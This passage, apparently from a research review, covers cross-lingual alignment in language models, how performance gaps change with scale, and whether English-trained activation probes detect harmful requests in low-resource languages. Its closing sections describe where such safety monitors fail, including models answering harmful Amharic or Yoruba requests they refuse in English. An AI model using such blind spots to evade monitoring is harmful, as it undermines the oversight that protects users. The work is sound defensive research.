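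A larger model trained on the same mix benefited more from the English text, nearly doubling the amount of French-only text needed to match its performance. This is some of the best evidence that adding parameters helps a rare language when the amount of text in that language is fixed. But this result is about prediction, and Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that an uneven split improves alignment between real languages. They compared the changes that equivalent sentences would make to the model's weights. These changes were far more similar with a 90/10 split than with equal shares in the cloned languages (0.53 compared with 0.07), but slightly more similar with equal shares in English and French.

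French was rare only in this experiment and is close to English in vocabulary and grammar. If even French gains so little from English, a language like Amharic might gain less at this scale.

### Varying the share of English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained models with 178 million parameters on different mixes of five real languages. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally, so the share of Arabic fell from 20% to 2.5% as the share of English rose. All the models used one tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of each language, so tokenization couldn't explain differences between the models.

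In every mix, features were most evenly shared between languages in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English, so a shared space doesn't require a dominant language. But a dominant language does seem to bring the other languages' features closer to its own. As the share of English rose, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with each other (89%) than with English.

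Arabic still joined the shared space with a 2.5% share of the corpus, which shows that a language can be included even when other languages have far more text. It doesn't show that the amount of text is unimportant, because a small share of a large corpus can be plenty of text, and none of the five languages is low-resource.

The researchers also trained models with only four layers and 68 million parameters. Sharing did not rise in the middle layers of these models, so the researchers suggested that the pattern needs a minimum model size. However, they trained the smaller models on short, simple stories and the larger ones on web text, so size and data changed together here too.

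Two further results suggest that creating a shared space is not the main way more text helps. Despite its balanced training, the tokenizer broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. Extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German changed a model's features most in the late layers, which turn shared meanings into words. A model may therefore do badly in a language whose meanings it already represents well.

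### What happens during training

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, show how alignment changes as the model reads more text. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied checkpoints of BLOOM, the only recent multilingual model family that had made them public. For each language and each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons that best predicted whether a sentence in that language contained the concept. Early in training, different languages mostly relied on different neurons. By step 400,000 of training the 560-million-parameter model, two languages shared on average about a sixth of a concept's 500 neurons, and they shared the most in the middle layers.

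They then activated the "earthquake" neurons found from Spanish text and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons had come to represent the concept in a way that no longer depended on Spanish. Neurons found from Swahili text did not lead the model to write Swahili at any checkpoint. For a low-resource language, then, sharing can mean that neurons found from its text lead the model to write in English rather than in that language.

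BLOOM also allows a comparison of models that differ in little besides parameter count. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examined versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on about 341 billion tokens with the same corpus and tokenizer. For grammatical properties such as number and gender, the study identified the 50 activation dimensions that carried the most information in each language. Its alignment score is the share of these dimensions that two languages have in common.

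The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of its training. In both smaller models, the overlap fell almost to zero at one checkpoint, and only the 1.1-billion-parameter model recovered. The overlap grew steadily only in the largest model, so Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment may improve predictably with scale only above a certain size.

There are reasons to doubt both parts of this result. The score is biased towards narrow models, because two random sets of 50 dimensions overlap by 4.9% on average when there are 1,024 dimensions and by 2.4% when there are 2,048. This inflates the smallest model's lead, though probably not by enough to explain it. The largest model had only four usable checkpoints, so a similar collapse could have happened between two of them and been missed. The smaller models also got worse at English when their overlap collapsed, and Wang and colleagues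 acknowledge that faulty checkpoints may have been the cause.

Peng and Søgaard's BLOOMZ results are more informative here because BLOOMZ models are fine-tuned versions of BLOOM. Extra parameters improved the results for Basque, which was in the training data, but not for Thai, which was absent from it. Part of the Basque gain could come from the larger model's wider activations, although the added width didn't help with Thai.

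### The curse of multilinguality

Languages in the same model compete for its parameters, so adding more languages can make the model worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023) measured it by training over 10,000 small models in 252 languages. They varied the amount of text in a target language and then added text from ten other languages, keeping the target language's tokenizer fixed.

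They expressed each result as the amount of text in the target language alone that would give the same performance:

| Text in the target language | Effect of adding other languages |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Helps if the added text is at least 100 million tokens; at best like having 33% more text |
| 10 million tokens | Adding a billion tokens hurts, except in the largest models |
| 100 million tokens | Adding a billion tokens hurts at every model size |
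| 1 billion tokens | Adding a billion tokens is like losing 63% of the text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest |

Adding text in other languages helps the languages with the least text and hurts the others. For those with the least, adding text from similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the target language, compared with up to 22% for dissimilar languages. Similarity in grammar explained about a quarter of the variation in performance, and shared vocabulary and geography explained little more.

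Larger models gained more in low-resource languages and lost less in high-resource ones. With a million tokens in the target language, the best gain was 33% in the largest models and 12% in the smallest. If this trend continues, a much larger model should have enough capacity for every language and should benefit more from related languages when learning low-resource ones.

But the gains are small compared with the shortage of text. A third of a million tokens is roughly two or three novels, while the high-resource languages in the study had a thousand times as much text as the low-resource ones. Chang and colleagues also found that models of all sizes performed about equally well when trained on a million tokens of one language and no others. Larger models therefore help a low-resource language mainly by learning more from other languages.

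It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The largest model in the study had 45 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 1,500 times as many. Languages may hardly compete for capacity in a model that large, and transfer between them may be much stronger. The study also measured how well models predict text and did not measure cross-lingual alignment.

That distinction matters because limited capacity could worsen performance and improve alignment at the same time. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute sharing to a lack of room for separate copies, which should matter less as models grow. Schäfer and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since ten equal clones helped each other in a model where two did not. But Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same growth in sharing in BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter model as in its 560-million-parameter one. Limited capacity may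 therefore encourage sharing, but evidently sharing still develops in larger models.

### How much of the accuracy gap do language features explain?

For large current models, researchers mostly have to rely on statistics. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of seven open-weight models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. After accounting for the model and the benchmark, it found that a language's scores typically deviated from the average by 7.8 percentage points on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning.

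They then added observable features of each language, namely its Joshi class, script, family, and distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The typical deviation fell to 3.5 points on understanding and 2.1 on reasoning. These features explain 79% of the variance between languages on understanding (90% interval 57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning (73% to 99%).

Training data may account for more than the remaining 21% and 8%. The Joshi class is a rough measure of how much text a language has, and script and family are related to it because so many high-resource languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. For a language like Amharic, which scores low, a statistical model can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of having few texts in that script.

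Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that some models do unexpectedly well or badly in particular languages, typically by about 5 points, even after accounting for all the measured features. These deviations account for 6.9% of the variance in understanding scores and 9.4% in reasoning scores. Both figures are shares of the total variance, which includes differences between models and benchmarks, so we can't add them to the 79% and 92% above. The researchers think the cause is almost certainly the choice of training text, but they had no information about that text. Fine-tuning could also favour particular languages.

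The strongest single predictor was the CKA between a language and English at the model's middle layer. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. This shows that alignment is related to performance, but it doesn't show what produces alignment. The analysis doesn't include the number of parameters, so it can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

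### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would vary the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of text in a language $D$ independently. Suppose that the alignment score $A$ of a language then follows

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A}=\alpha+\beta\ln N+\gamma\ln D+\delta\,\ln N\,\ln D$$

Here $\alpha$ covers everything particular to the language, such as its script and its relatives. For the same language with a large and a small amount of text, the gap in log-odds is

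$$(\gamma+\delta\ln N)\,\ln\frac{D_{\text{high}}}{D_{\text{low}}}$$

The general benefit of size, $\beta$, has dropped out, so larger models could align every language better without narrowing this gap. Assuming text helps alignment, the gap narrows with size only if $\delta$ is negative, meaning parameters can partly replace text. If $\delta$ is positive, text helps larger models more and the gap widens. In Llama 3.1, the log-odds gaps between Irish and two groups of African languages hardly changed from 8B to 70B. That would fit a $\delta$ near zero, but those languages differ in more than their amount of text.

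To estimate these numbers, researchers could take twelve languages that each have at least 1,000 MB of text and divide them into three groups of four. The twelve should include languages that are normally high-resource, such as French, and languages that are normally low-resource, such as Swahili. In each training mix, one group would have 10 MB per language, another 100 MB and the third 1,000 MB. Across three mixes, every language would appear once at each amount, while the total would stay nearly constant. Training models of 100 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each mix would take nine runs, or 18 if each run is repeated once.

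The English text, the tokenizer and the number of passes through each text should stay the same. Researchers would score all the models on the same sentences, after projecting their activations onto the same number of dimensions. If French with 10 MB aligned as poorly as Swahili with 10 MB, the shortage of text would explain Swahili's usually poor alignment. If French still did much better, the cause would have to be something other than the amount of text, such as French's similarity to English or the way the tokenizer splits it.

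Researchers could run a version of this experiment without training new models, by computing MEXA scores for BLOOM models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters in languages such as Yoruba and Wolof that were in the training text. This would isolate the effect of parameters much better than the Llama comparison does. The effect of the amount of training text would remain uncertain, because that amount would be the same for each language in every model.

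## Do performance gaps between languages shrink as models grow?

In four of five open-weight model families, the larger model has a smaller gap between English and other languages on exam questions. On tasks that require a series of actions, the gap doesn't close in the one family researchers have tested. Some of this disagreement comes from the tests, because a model that scores close to chance in every language shows hardly any gap.

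### Performance as indirect evidence

MEXA, CKA and feature counts all require a model's activations. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so they can evaluate the largest models only by their outputs. The developers don't publish parameter counts either, so comparisons by size still rely on open-weight models.

A performance gap is only indirect evidence about representations. A model may represent an Amharic question well and still answer it wrongly because it lacks the fact, can't phrase the answer in Amharic or was given a bad translation. It may also answer correctly using language-specific features. Refusal rates are even harder to interpret, because they depend on safety training as well as understanding.

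Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, ruled out one of these explanations by keeping the question and the answer in English and changing only the language of the passage. Five models from different laboratories read articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, from Icelandic to Fon, a language of Benin. The average score for word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.456 for English passages and about 0.078 lower for the 16 languages. The gap tended to be larger in lower Joshi classes (the rank correlation was −0.59), although Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. Models therefore have trouble reading low-resource languages, not just writing them. The study doesn't show whether larger models have less trouble.

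### Exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, so each model answered the same question in its original language and in English. The analysis of model size used only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those on mathematics and physics, so missing local knowledge is unlikely to be mistaken for a language problem.

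They fitted a regression to 22 open-weight models from six families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Without its terms for the family, language and question, it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln N+\beta_2\,c+\beta_3\,c\,\ln N$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\ln N$ is the log of the parameter count, minus its average, and $c$ is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is −0.371, so a model of average size does worse in the original language. The gap narrows with size if $\beta_3$ is positive. Its estimate is 0.079, but the credible interval runs from −0.214 to 0.447, and Romanou and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence of narrowing.

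Taken at face value, the estimate means that a model ten times the average size would have about half the gap. But the gap would more than double at one end of the interval and reverse at the other, so the result doesn't show that the gap stays the same.

The average accuracies within each family look more encouraging. This table shows accuracy in English minus accuracy in the original language, in percentage points:

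| Family | Sizes | Gap in the smallest model | Gap in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B and 32B | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B to 27B | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B to 32B | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The gap narrows as models grow in every family except Apertus, even when measured in log-odds. The regression may not show this because it also includes models with fewer than a billion parameters. Those models probably do little better than guessing in any language, so their gaps would be small. If the gap first grows with size and then shrinks, a straight line fitted to all the models could be almost flat.

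Some of the narrowing may reflect better instruction-following rather than better understanding. The models had to answer in a set format, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. A small model may get the format wrong more often when the question is in Yoruba. The averages also don't show whether low-resource languages gained more than others.

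Three of the four closed models now score higher on these questions, on average, in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English, perhaps partly because of errors in the machine translation. But its scores vary widely by language. Across all question types, it scored 94% in Turkish, 45% in Ewe and 23% in Oromo, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The exams differ between languages, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Gemini also scored only 32% in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, so I suspect some of the questions are faulty.

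### Agent tasks in the Qwen3.5 family

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested models as agents completing tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The researchers machine-translated the tasks and the apps' contents from English into ten languages. Most of these languages, including Spanish, Japanese and German, are not low-resource under any common definition.

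Caciolai and colleagues compared four Qwen3.5 models. Three use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt, calculated from the published averages and gaps. Rows are ordered by average score, which appears to be the order in which they list the gaps.

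| Total parameters | Active parameters | English | Other ten languages | Gap | Others as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 3B | 17.9 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 55% |
| 122B | 10B | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27B | 27B | 27.6 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397B | 17B | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 60% |

The results of Caciolai and colleagues support the claim that the gap doesn't close as models grow, but not their stronger conclusion that it widens. The gap widens more clearly with the models' scores than with their size. In order of total parameters, the gaps are 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points. As a share of the English score, the other languages' scores are slightly higher in the largest model than in the 35B one, and the log-odds gap is nearly the same in both (about 0.7).

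Translation errors may also make the gap grow. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the model's own failures, 35% to defects in the translated tasks and 10% to the automatic grader. A task that translation has made unsolvable adds to the gap only if the model can solve it in English. As a model improves in English, it solves the English versions of more of these tasks, so this part of the gap grows even if the model understands every language equally well.

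### Floor effects in tests of grammar

A floor effect occurs when scores are too close to the lowest meaningful level for a test to show differences between them. When each question has two options, that level is 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found a clear example in Gemma 3. They used pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". In the direct test, a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the other test, the model is prompted to identify the grammatical sentence. The difference between the two scores measures how much grammatical knowledge a model has but doesn't express when prompted.

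In the seven languages with the most web text, this difference fell from 22.8 points in the 1B model to 3.8 in the 27B model. In the 36 languages with the least, it rose from 3.5 to 4.7. Chen and Jumelet explain that direct accuracy in these 36 languages is close to chance, which leaves little room for a difference. If so, the small differences don't show that small models express their knowledge better in low-resource languages, or that scale doesn't help there.

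For the 27B model, raw score differences understate the loss in low-resource languages, where accuracy was closer to chance. Direct accuracy in this group averaged 61.7%, or 11.7 points above chance, and the model lost 4.7 of those points when asked outright. In the high-resource group, it lost 3.8 of 45.2 points above chance. The raw losses are almost equal, but the model failed to express about 40% of its measurable knowledge in the low-resource group and 8% in the high-resource group. This comparison is rough because the low-resource average combines languages at chance with others well above it.

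The same problem affects gaps between languages. A model that guesses in every language has no gap. As it improves in English, a gap opens, and it closes only if performance in the other languages catches up. A study of small models may therefore find that the gap widens with size, while a study of larger ones finds that it narrows.

Individual languages in the Gemma 3 study are at different points on this path. These are the direct scores of the base models, before training to follow instructions:

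| Language | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Northern Kurdish | 71.0% | 80.9% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Livvi | 67.9% | 70.5% | 73.7% | 83.2% |
| Erzya | 56.5% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

As models grow, the gap between English and Northern Kurdish, which has a moderate amount of web text, narrows from 28 points to 8. Livvi and Erzya both have very little web text. Livvi scores still rise by 15 points, perhaps because the language is closely related to Finnish, while scores for Erzya, a more distant relative, stay near chance. Part of the narrowing occurs because English scores are already at the ceiling. The test covers only grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject.

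Instruction training lowered direct accuracy in most languages. Between the 1B and 27B models, the loss shrank from 23% to 7% of above-chance accuracy in the high-resource group and from 36% to 21% in the low-resource group, so the difference between the groups hardly changed.

### Larger and newer models in low-resource languages

Translation provides some of the better evidence that model size helps low-resource languages most. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes models built to translate 1,600 languages. The 1-billion-parameter model does slightly worse than the larger ones in most languages, and the gap is widest in the hardest languages. The paper suggests that a small model may learn less efficiently from very little text, or generalize less well to languages it was not trained on.

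*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses mathematical problems to estimate how far model size can compensate for a shortage of text. Doubling a model's parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.99, while doubling the number of web pages in a language raised them by 0.25. One doubling of size therefore had about the same effect as four doublings of text. By this estimate, a model needs to be about three times larger to perform equally well in Marathi.

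A fixed exchange rate like this implies a constant gap in log-odds, but the gap in percentage points can still shrink. If Marathi needs a model three times larger than English does, its log-odds are about 1.6 lower at any given size. A model that scores 50% in English would then score 17% in Marathi, and one that scores 95% in English would score 80% in Marathi. The gap would fall from 33 points to 15 even though the disadvantage measured by the regression stayed the same.

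Newer models also do better in low-resource languages, although we can't tell how much of this comes from size. *M-GATE* (2026) compares translation scores by release date. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages. *M-GATE* notes that high-resource languages had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain all of the narrowing, since the low-resource average rose by more than half.

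In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 on reading questions in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8 and 65.8. The open-weight models did far worse in low-resource languages than in English, especially in translation. Closed models are probably larger on the whole than open-weight ones, but they may also have been trained on more or better text in these languages.

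Anthropic reports that its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.4% as high in Spanish as in English, while the higher-tier Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.1% as high. This is only a rough comparison of scale, because the models may also differ in training. The difference is small, and Spanish is a high-resource language.

### More similar representations without more consistent answers

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took unfinished English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They checked whether the model's top completions, correct or not, matched those for the original statement. They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the model's representations of the two statements at each layer.

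The models had up to 10 billion parameters. Representations were more similar across languages in the largest XLM-R model and, up to the middle layers, in Llama 3.1 8B than in smaller models of the same families. Not every family showed this pattern, and size did little to make answers more consistent. In the larger Llama model, consistency for Arabic and Tamil recovered from the middle layers onwards but hit a bottleneck in the last layer. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

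Width may explain part of the rise in CKA, since Llama 3.1 8B's activations have twice as many dimensions as those of the 1B model. If so, the flat consistency scores would be less surprising.

But alignment does seem to affect answers. Ai and colleagues also examined versions of XLM-R that were trained to match words across languages or trained on text that mixes languages. These models had more similar representations across languages in the later layers and gave more consistent answers, particularly for languages that don't use the Latin script. Training on instructions in several languages, which doesn't target alignment directly, helped much less.

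A language's higher alignment score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model answers better in that language. MEXA scores correlate strongly with reading accuracy, but this correlation compares languages within one model. It indicates which languages are likely to do well, and doesn't show how much accuracy a language gains when its score rises from one model to the next.

Poor answers are also weak evidence that alignment is low. The bottleneck in Llama appeared in the last layer, but an auditor can probe the middle layers. If the meaning is intact there, the probe could work even in a language where the model answers badly.

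## Can a monitor trained on English activations detect harm in a low-resource language?

A monitor trained on English activations can usually tell harmful requests in a low-resource language from plainly harmless ones. It does much worse when the harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. Its alarm threshold may also be wrong for the new language, even if it ranks requests correctly. Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters more. They have tested their harm probes only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so we know little about the effect of scale.

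### How a probe moves from English to another language

To build such a monitor, researchers run harmful and harmless English prompts through a model and record the last token's activation at one layer. They look for a direction $w$ along which the two groups differ. The simplest choice is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Logistic regression instead weights the dimensions to best separate the groups. A prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with $w$, and the monitor flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

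Transferring the probe means applying the same $w$, and often the same threshold, to prompts in another language. As in retrieval, the fixed offset that a language adds to its activations doesn't change the order of its scores, but differences that vary from prompt to prompt can. The offset still matters for a monitor because it can lower every score and leave harmful prompts below the English threshold.

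Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC can't show that a threshold is badly placed, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. A probe that responds only to violent words could score close to 1.0 against requests for recipes and close to 0.5 against questions about the history of war.

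### What a lower score and a weaker signal do to detection

A worked example shows how different these two failures are. Suppose harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful average is higher by $d$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms lies 1.645 above the harmless average. If all scores in another language are lower by $\delta$, the share of harmful prompts that the English threshold catches is

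$$\Phi(d-1.645-\delta)$$

An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to $d=3.29$, so the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts in English. The table compares a threshold set for the language with an English threshold when all scores have fallen by 1.5 standard deviations:

| AUROC in the language | Caught with a threshold set for the language | Caught with the English threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 56% |
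| 0.85 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.79 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.56 | 8% | Under 1% |

In the top row, resetting the threshold raises the detection rate from 56% back to 95%. Without the reset, false alarms also fall, from 5% to less than 0.1%, so the problem would be easy to overlook. An operator would see few alerts and might conclude that people who write in that language rarely ask for anything harmful.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 is a poor monitor at any threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate it catches 31% of harmful prompts, and to catch 95% it must flag 69% of harmless ones. The table also shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 can perform poorly when false alarms must be kept low.

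### The case that the signal is present but shifted

Models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages that they would refuse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines whether the models fail to represent the harm or represent it without acting on it. The study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. Six were low-resource, defined as having less than 0.1% of the text in Common Crawl: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

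On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in all 23 languages along it. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. Some of the high scores were in languages where the model rarely refused. In Amharic, for example, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests, but a classifier built from the high-resource directions and calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples labelled 83.6% of those requests as harmful.

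In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so a threshold taken from high-resource languages could work badly, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and one or two harmless prompts in the target language often improved classification. With so few examples, resetting the threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures to refuse.

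This is good evidence that the signal is not completely absent, but it could still be weaker. If scores fall further for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, the two groups move closer together and AUROC falls too. A couple of examples can be enough to place a threshold between two well-separated groups, but setting a 5% false alarm rate takes many harmless prompts, because the threshold then depends on the few that score highest.

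Llama's results are also less reassuring than the AUROC figures suggest. Aziz and colleagues tested classifiers that used ten directions, with between 0 and 64 calibration examples of each kind. The average F-score in low-resource languages was 0.90 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.72 in Llama. The test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, so a classifier that labelled every prompt harmful would score about 0.70.

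In some languages, the difference in refusals between Gemma and Llama roughly matches the difference in their alignment. Amharic, for example, aligns with English much better in Gemma. Yoruba aligns about equally poorly in both models, but Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 20.8% for Llama. Safety training probably explains part of the difference in refusals.

### The reply: harmless prompts that look harmful

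*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that this test was too easy. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and their harmful ones from collections of dangerous requests. A probe could therefore separate the two by vocabulary or style without representing harm. Prompts like those from Alpaca are easy negatives, while hard negatives are harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones.

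A result from Aziz and colleagues gives this some support. When they tested their classifiers on other collections of harmful prompts, the classifiers did worst on information hazards. Privacy leaks and misleading information were among the main sources of error, and Aziz and colleagues note that such prompts are worded less directly than many requests about weapons or illegal acts.

Balani and Panda trained logistic regression probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then tested them in nine other languages without refitting. For the easy test they paired harmful requests from AdvBench with Alpaca instructions. For the hard test they used XSTest, a collection built to reveal when models refuse safe requests because of their wording. Each test had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, which they translated with a 600-million-parameter model from NLLB. These are the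 AUROC values:

| Language | Their tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
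| Hindi | Mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probe's AUROC in Qwen fell from the easy test to the hard test by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource languages. In Aya, the average fall in low-resource languages was 0.251. The 95% interval for Amharic in Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

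Shifting all the scores equally would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain these falls. Balani and Panda therefore conclude that calibration is not the main problem. They accept that resetting a threshold can improve classification, but point out that it can do so even when the signal is weak. In the worked example, no threshold would let the probe for Telugu or Swahili catch more than about 31% of harmful prompts at a 5% false alarm rate.

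### Translation quality and tokenizer fertility

Bad translations might explain the AUROC losses on the harder test. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences. Languages with worse chrF scores did lose more AUROC in Qwen, with a correlation of −0.75, but this depended on Amharic, which had by far the lowest score. Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same chrF, about 68, but their AUROC fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively.

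Back-translation can miss errors that matter for this test. According to Bocconi University, XSTest includes homonyms and figurative phrases such as "killing time". A word-for-word Amharic translation of that phrase may sound violent or meaningless, yet still return to the original English when translated back. The chrF score would then be high even though the Amharic prompt had lost its harmless meaning. Mandarin and Arabic prompts could have the same problem, but the probe still scored about 0.96 in both, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

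Tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens per word, is another possible explanation. If a tokenizer cuts a prompt into many small pieces, less information about harm may reach the last token, the only one the probe reads. Balani and Panda counted the tokens in each translation per word of the English original. Qwen's tokenizer produced 1.07 for Mandarin, 5.16 for Amharic and 8.19 for Telugu. Higher fertility was correlated with larger falls in AUROC, at 0.59 in Qwen (not significant) and 0.72 in Aya (significant).

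Hindi doesn't fit this explanation well. Its fertility in Qwen was 5.34, slightly above Amharic's, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069. The web has far more text in Hindi than in Amharic, so a model may learn to piece Hindi words together from their fragments.

Nine languages are too few to separate these causes statistically. After controlling for chrF, the correlation between resource tier and the fall in AUROC was significant, at about 0.70 in both models. Controlling for fertility as well reduced it to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, neither of them significant. Fertility wasn't significant either after controlling for chrF and tier. The tier labels are also debatable, since NLLB's own two-way split lists Swahili as high-resource.

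### What else differed between the easy and hard tests

Balani and Panda wrongly describe XSTest's contrast set, which they used as the harmful prompts, as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts that serve as contrasts. In its code repository, the unsafe prompts also have type labels that begin with "contrast_". The counts of safe and unsafe prompts match the 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts in the experiment, so Balani and Panda probably labelled the data correctly and made the mistake only in the text, in which case it doesn't affect their results.

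The two tests use different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, which is a more serious problem. The harmful prompts in XSTest may be milder or less direct than those in AdvBench, which could make them harder to detect in Amharic regardless of the harmless prompts. A cleaner experiment would change only the harmless prompts.

The probes also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English for each test. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Cross-lingual alignment is usually strongest in the middle layers, so the probe at layer 23 may transfer badly partly because it is far from the middle. In Aya, the hard test used layer 20 of 32, which is closer to the middle, and AUROC still fell by almost as much as in Qwen. The choice of layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but scores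 at every layer would show whether it is.

Even hard negatives leave some cues in English. Balani and Panda cite a separate study in which an English probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmless prompts matched harmful ones in topic and form. Their own English probe scored 0.997 on XSTest, so it may have learned patterns specific to that dataset. If some of those patterns depend on English wording, the probe would fail in Amharic even if the model represented harm well in that language.

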